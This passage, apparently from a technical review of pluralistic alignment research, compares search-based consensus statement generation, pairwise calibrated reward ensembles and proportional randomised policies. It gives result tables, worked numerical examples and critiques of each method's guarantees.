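They measure success by perplexity, which is lower when a stand-in assigns the statement a higher probability. A perplexity of 2.87 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the stand-in gives the tokens is about 35%. A statement's score is the highest perplexity among the participants. The first test used three issues from the Habermas machine's data, with Llama 3.1 8B as both writer and stand-ins. Another test used five issues, with Gemma 2 9B writing the statements. GPT-4.1 also ranked the methods from each participant's perspective, and the last column gives the average of the worst ranks. Lower is better in every column.

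| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 samples | 6.35 | – | – | – |
| Best of 5 samples | – | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 samples | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas method with a prompted model | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
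| Original Habermas machine | 15.69 | – | – | – |

Beam search's strong results in the first column are weak evidence, because it was optimising almost the same number that the test measured. When a different model scored the statements, beam search did worse than taking the best of five samples. The best of 50 samples won every comparison it was in. Searching more widely did not reliably help either. When Gemma did the scoring, keeping eight unfinished statements instead of four raised the perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56. These results don't support searching token by token instead of sampling complete statements and choosing among them.

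### Is probability a measure of approval?

This all depends on whether people like the statements that their stand-ins would probably write. Blair and Larson tested this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements each. They compared the ratings with the average log-probability that Llama gave each statement as a paraphrase of the person's opinion. The correlation increased as they gave the model more of the opinion, but they describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text. So probability gives some information about approval, but not enough to treat a guarantee about probability as a guarantee about approval.

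The two can also be expected to differ because the probability of an exact text falls with its length. If a stand-in gives each token a probability of one half, a 20-token statement has about a thousandth of the probability of a 10-token one, but the extra length doesn't make people like it a thousand times less. Dividing the log-probability by the length, as the perplexity measure does, corrects this for single statements, but the utilities in the core guarantee have no such correction.

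Generic language is a bigger problem. A stand-in may give the phrase "we should work together" a high probability for every participant just because it is common. Direct preference optimization avoids this by comparing each probability with the base policy's, but Blair and Larson use the stand-in's probability alone. Suppose a bland phrase has a probability of 50% whether or not the prompt includes the person's opinion, while including it raises a specific proposal's probability from 2% to 10%. The search would choose the bland phrase, although only the proposal reflects what the person wrote.

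Generic text might have less of an advantage if the utility were the difference between a model's probabilities with and without a user profile, such as one saying that it was morning. In one of their tests, they replaced "spaghetti" with "pancakes" in a sentence about what the user was going to eat, and this difference changed most at that word. They didn't try using it as the utility in the search experiments.

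### Keeping several policies

Another option is to keep several policies instead of forcing one to represent everybody. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small collection of weighted reward functions, then train a policy on each one. A system could show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

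The collection is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the reward functions that prefer y to y′ matches the share of people who do. Writing this weight as p̂(y ≻ y′), the average squared error must be at most ε:

E[ ( p̂(y ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′) )² ] ≤ ε

The average covers pairs of responses drawn from the base policy, so the definition does not need a fixed list of candidate responses. But rare responses hardly affect the average, as with Qiu's guarantee of average agreement. A response that the base policy gives once in 1,000 times can add at most about 0.002 to the error.

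The number of reward functions needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed squared error, and does not depend on the number of people or responses. Suppose each reward function copies the preferences of one of k randomly chosen people. If a share P of the population prefers one response to another, the expected squared error for that pair is P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some collection of 25 reward functions has an error of at most 0.01, or about ten percentage points on a typical pair. Finding such a collection is harder, because developers don't know anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even for one prompt, a finite list of responses and known preference probabilities.

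They also prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree too often with the population without losing all calibration. This guarantee is weak at realistic levels of disagreement. To guarantee an error of at most 0.04 afterward, developers can remove only functions that disagree with people more than six times as often as the best possible function does. In the least divided of their four datasets, the average majority was 84%, so even the best function disagrees about 16% of the time. Almost no reward function would disagree six times as often, or 96% of the time.

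In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each on the errors that the earlier ones leave. Two to four models based on Llama 3 8B matched people's votes better than any single reward function that always backs one side. This is a low standard, because if people split 60–40, such a function is wrong by 40 percentage points, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%. The result shows that a few policies can represent disagreement that one deterministic choice cannot, but it doesn't show that the collection predicts preferences better than a standard reward model.

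Matching how the population splits on every pair of responses does not guarantee that people get their favourites, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of the population ranks three responses a-b-c and the other half ranks them c-b-a, so people are evenly split on every pair. Two equally weighted reward functions with the rankings b-a-c and c-a-b reproduce these splits, but a system that picks between their policies may give b half the time, although b is nobody's first choice.

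### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, focus on first choices and return one randomised policy. If a share wᵢ of people rank response yᵢ first, they want the policy to give it a probability of at least α · wᵢ, with α as close to 1 as possible. Pairwise data doesn't reveal these shares, but it limits them. Everyone who ranks yᵢ first also prefers it to each alternative, so wᵢ can be no higher than

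uᵢ = the lowest value of P(yᵢ ≻ y) over all other responses y

Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to uᵢ. In the colour example, the limits are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the policy gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%, exactly the shares of first choices. The match is less exact for the 23 annotators whose majorities form a cycle:

| Response | Share of first choices | Limit uᵢ | Probability under the rule |
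|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 8/23 | 28% |
| B | 39% | 11/23 | 38% |
| C | 26% | 10/23 | 34% |

A gets 79% of its proportional share, the lowest of the three. Dividing 1 by the sum of the limits gives a guaranteed minimum, also 79% here, so developers can calculate it without knowing anyone's first choice.

The rule also limits manipulation. A group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For a group of 20%, this limit is 60%, which is high.

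Unlike pairwise calibration, this method needs a finite list of M responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based on pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of each proportional share. With 100 responses, that is 2%. Duplicate responses also change the result. If the list contains two copies of blue and people choose between them at random, each copy has a limit of 0.5, and their combined probability rises from 60% to 71%.

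Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule, which gives a Condorcet winner all the probability. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves gradually from one to the other, and the table shows the fully proportional version. The win rate is measured against a random choice for films and against the original model for the other tasks. The last column shows how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

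| Task | Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | Proportional | 60% | 49% |
| 20 films | Standard reward learning | 78% | 0% |
| 20 films | Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| 10 colours, Qwen2.5-3B | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| 10 colours, Qwen2.5-3B | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise, Qwen2.5-3B | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
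| Level of expertise, Qwen2.5-3B | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 13% |
| Writing style, Qwen2.5-3B | Proportional | 84% | 50% |
| Writing style, Qwen2.5-3B | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 38% |

The trade-off is clear for films and colours, where the alternatives are a short list. The difference is much smaller for open-ended text, especially for levels of expertise. To measure proportionality in the text, the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort each answer into one of a few groups. The candidates in that test are therefore kinds of answer, and someone has to decide which kinds count as different before anyone can tell whether each group received its share.
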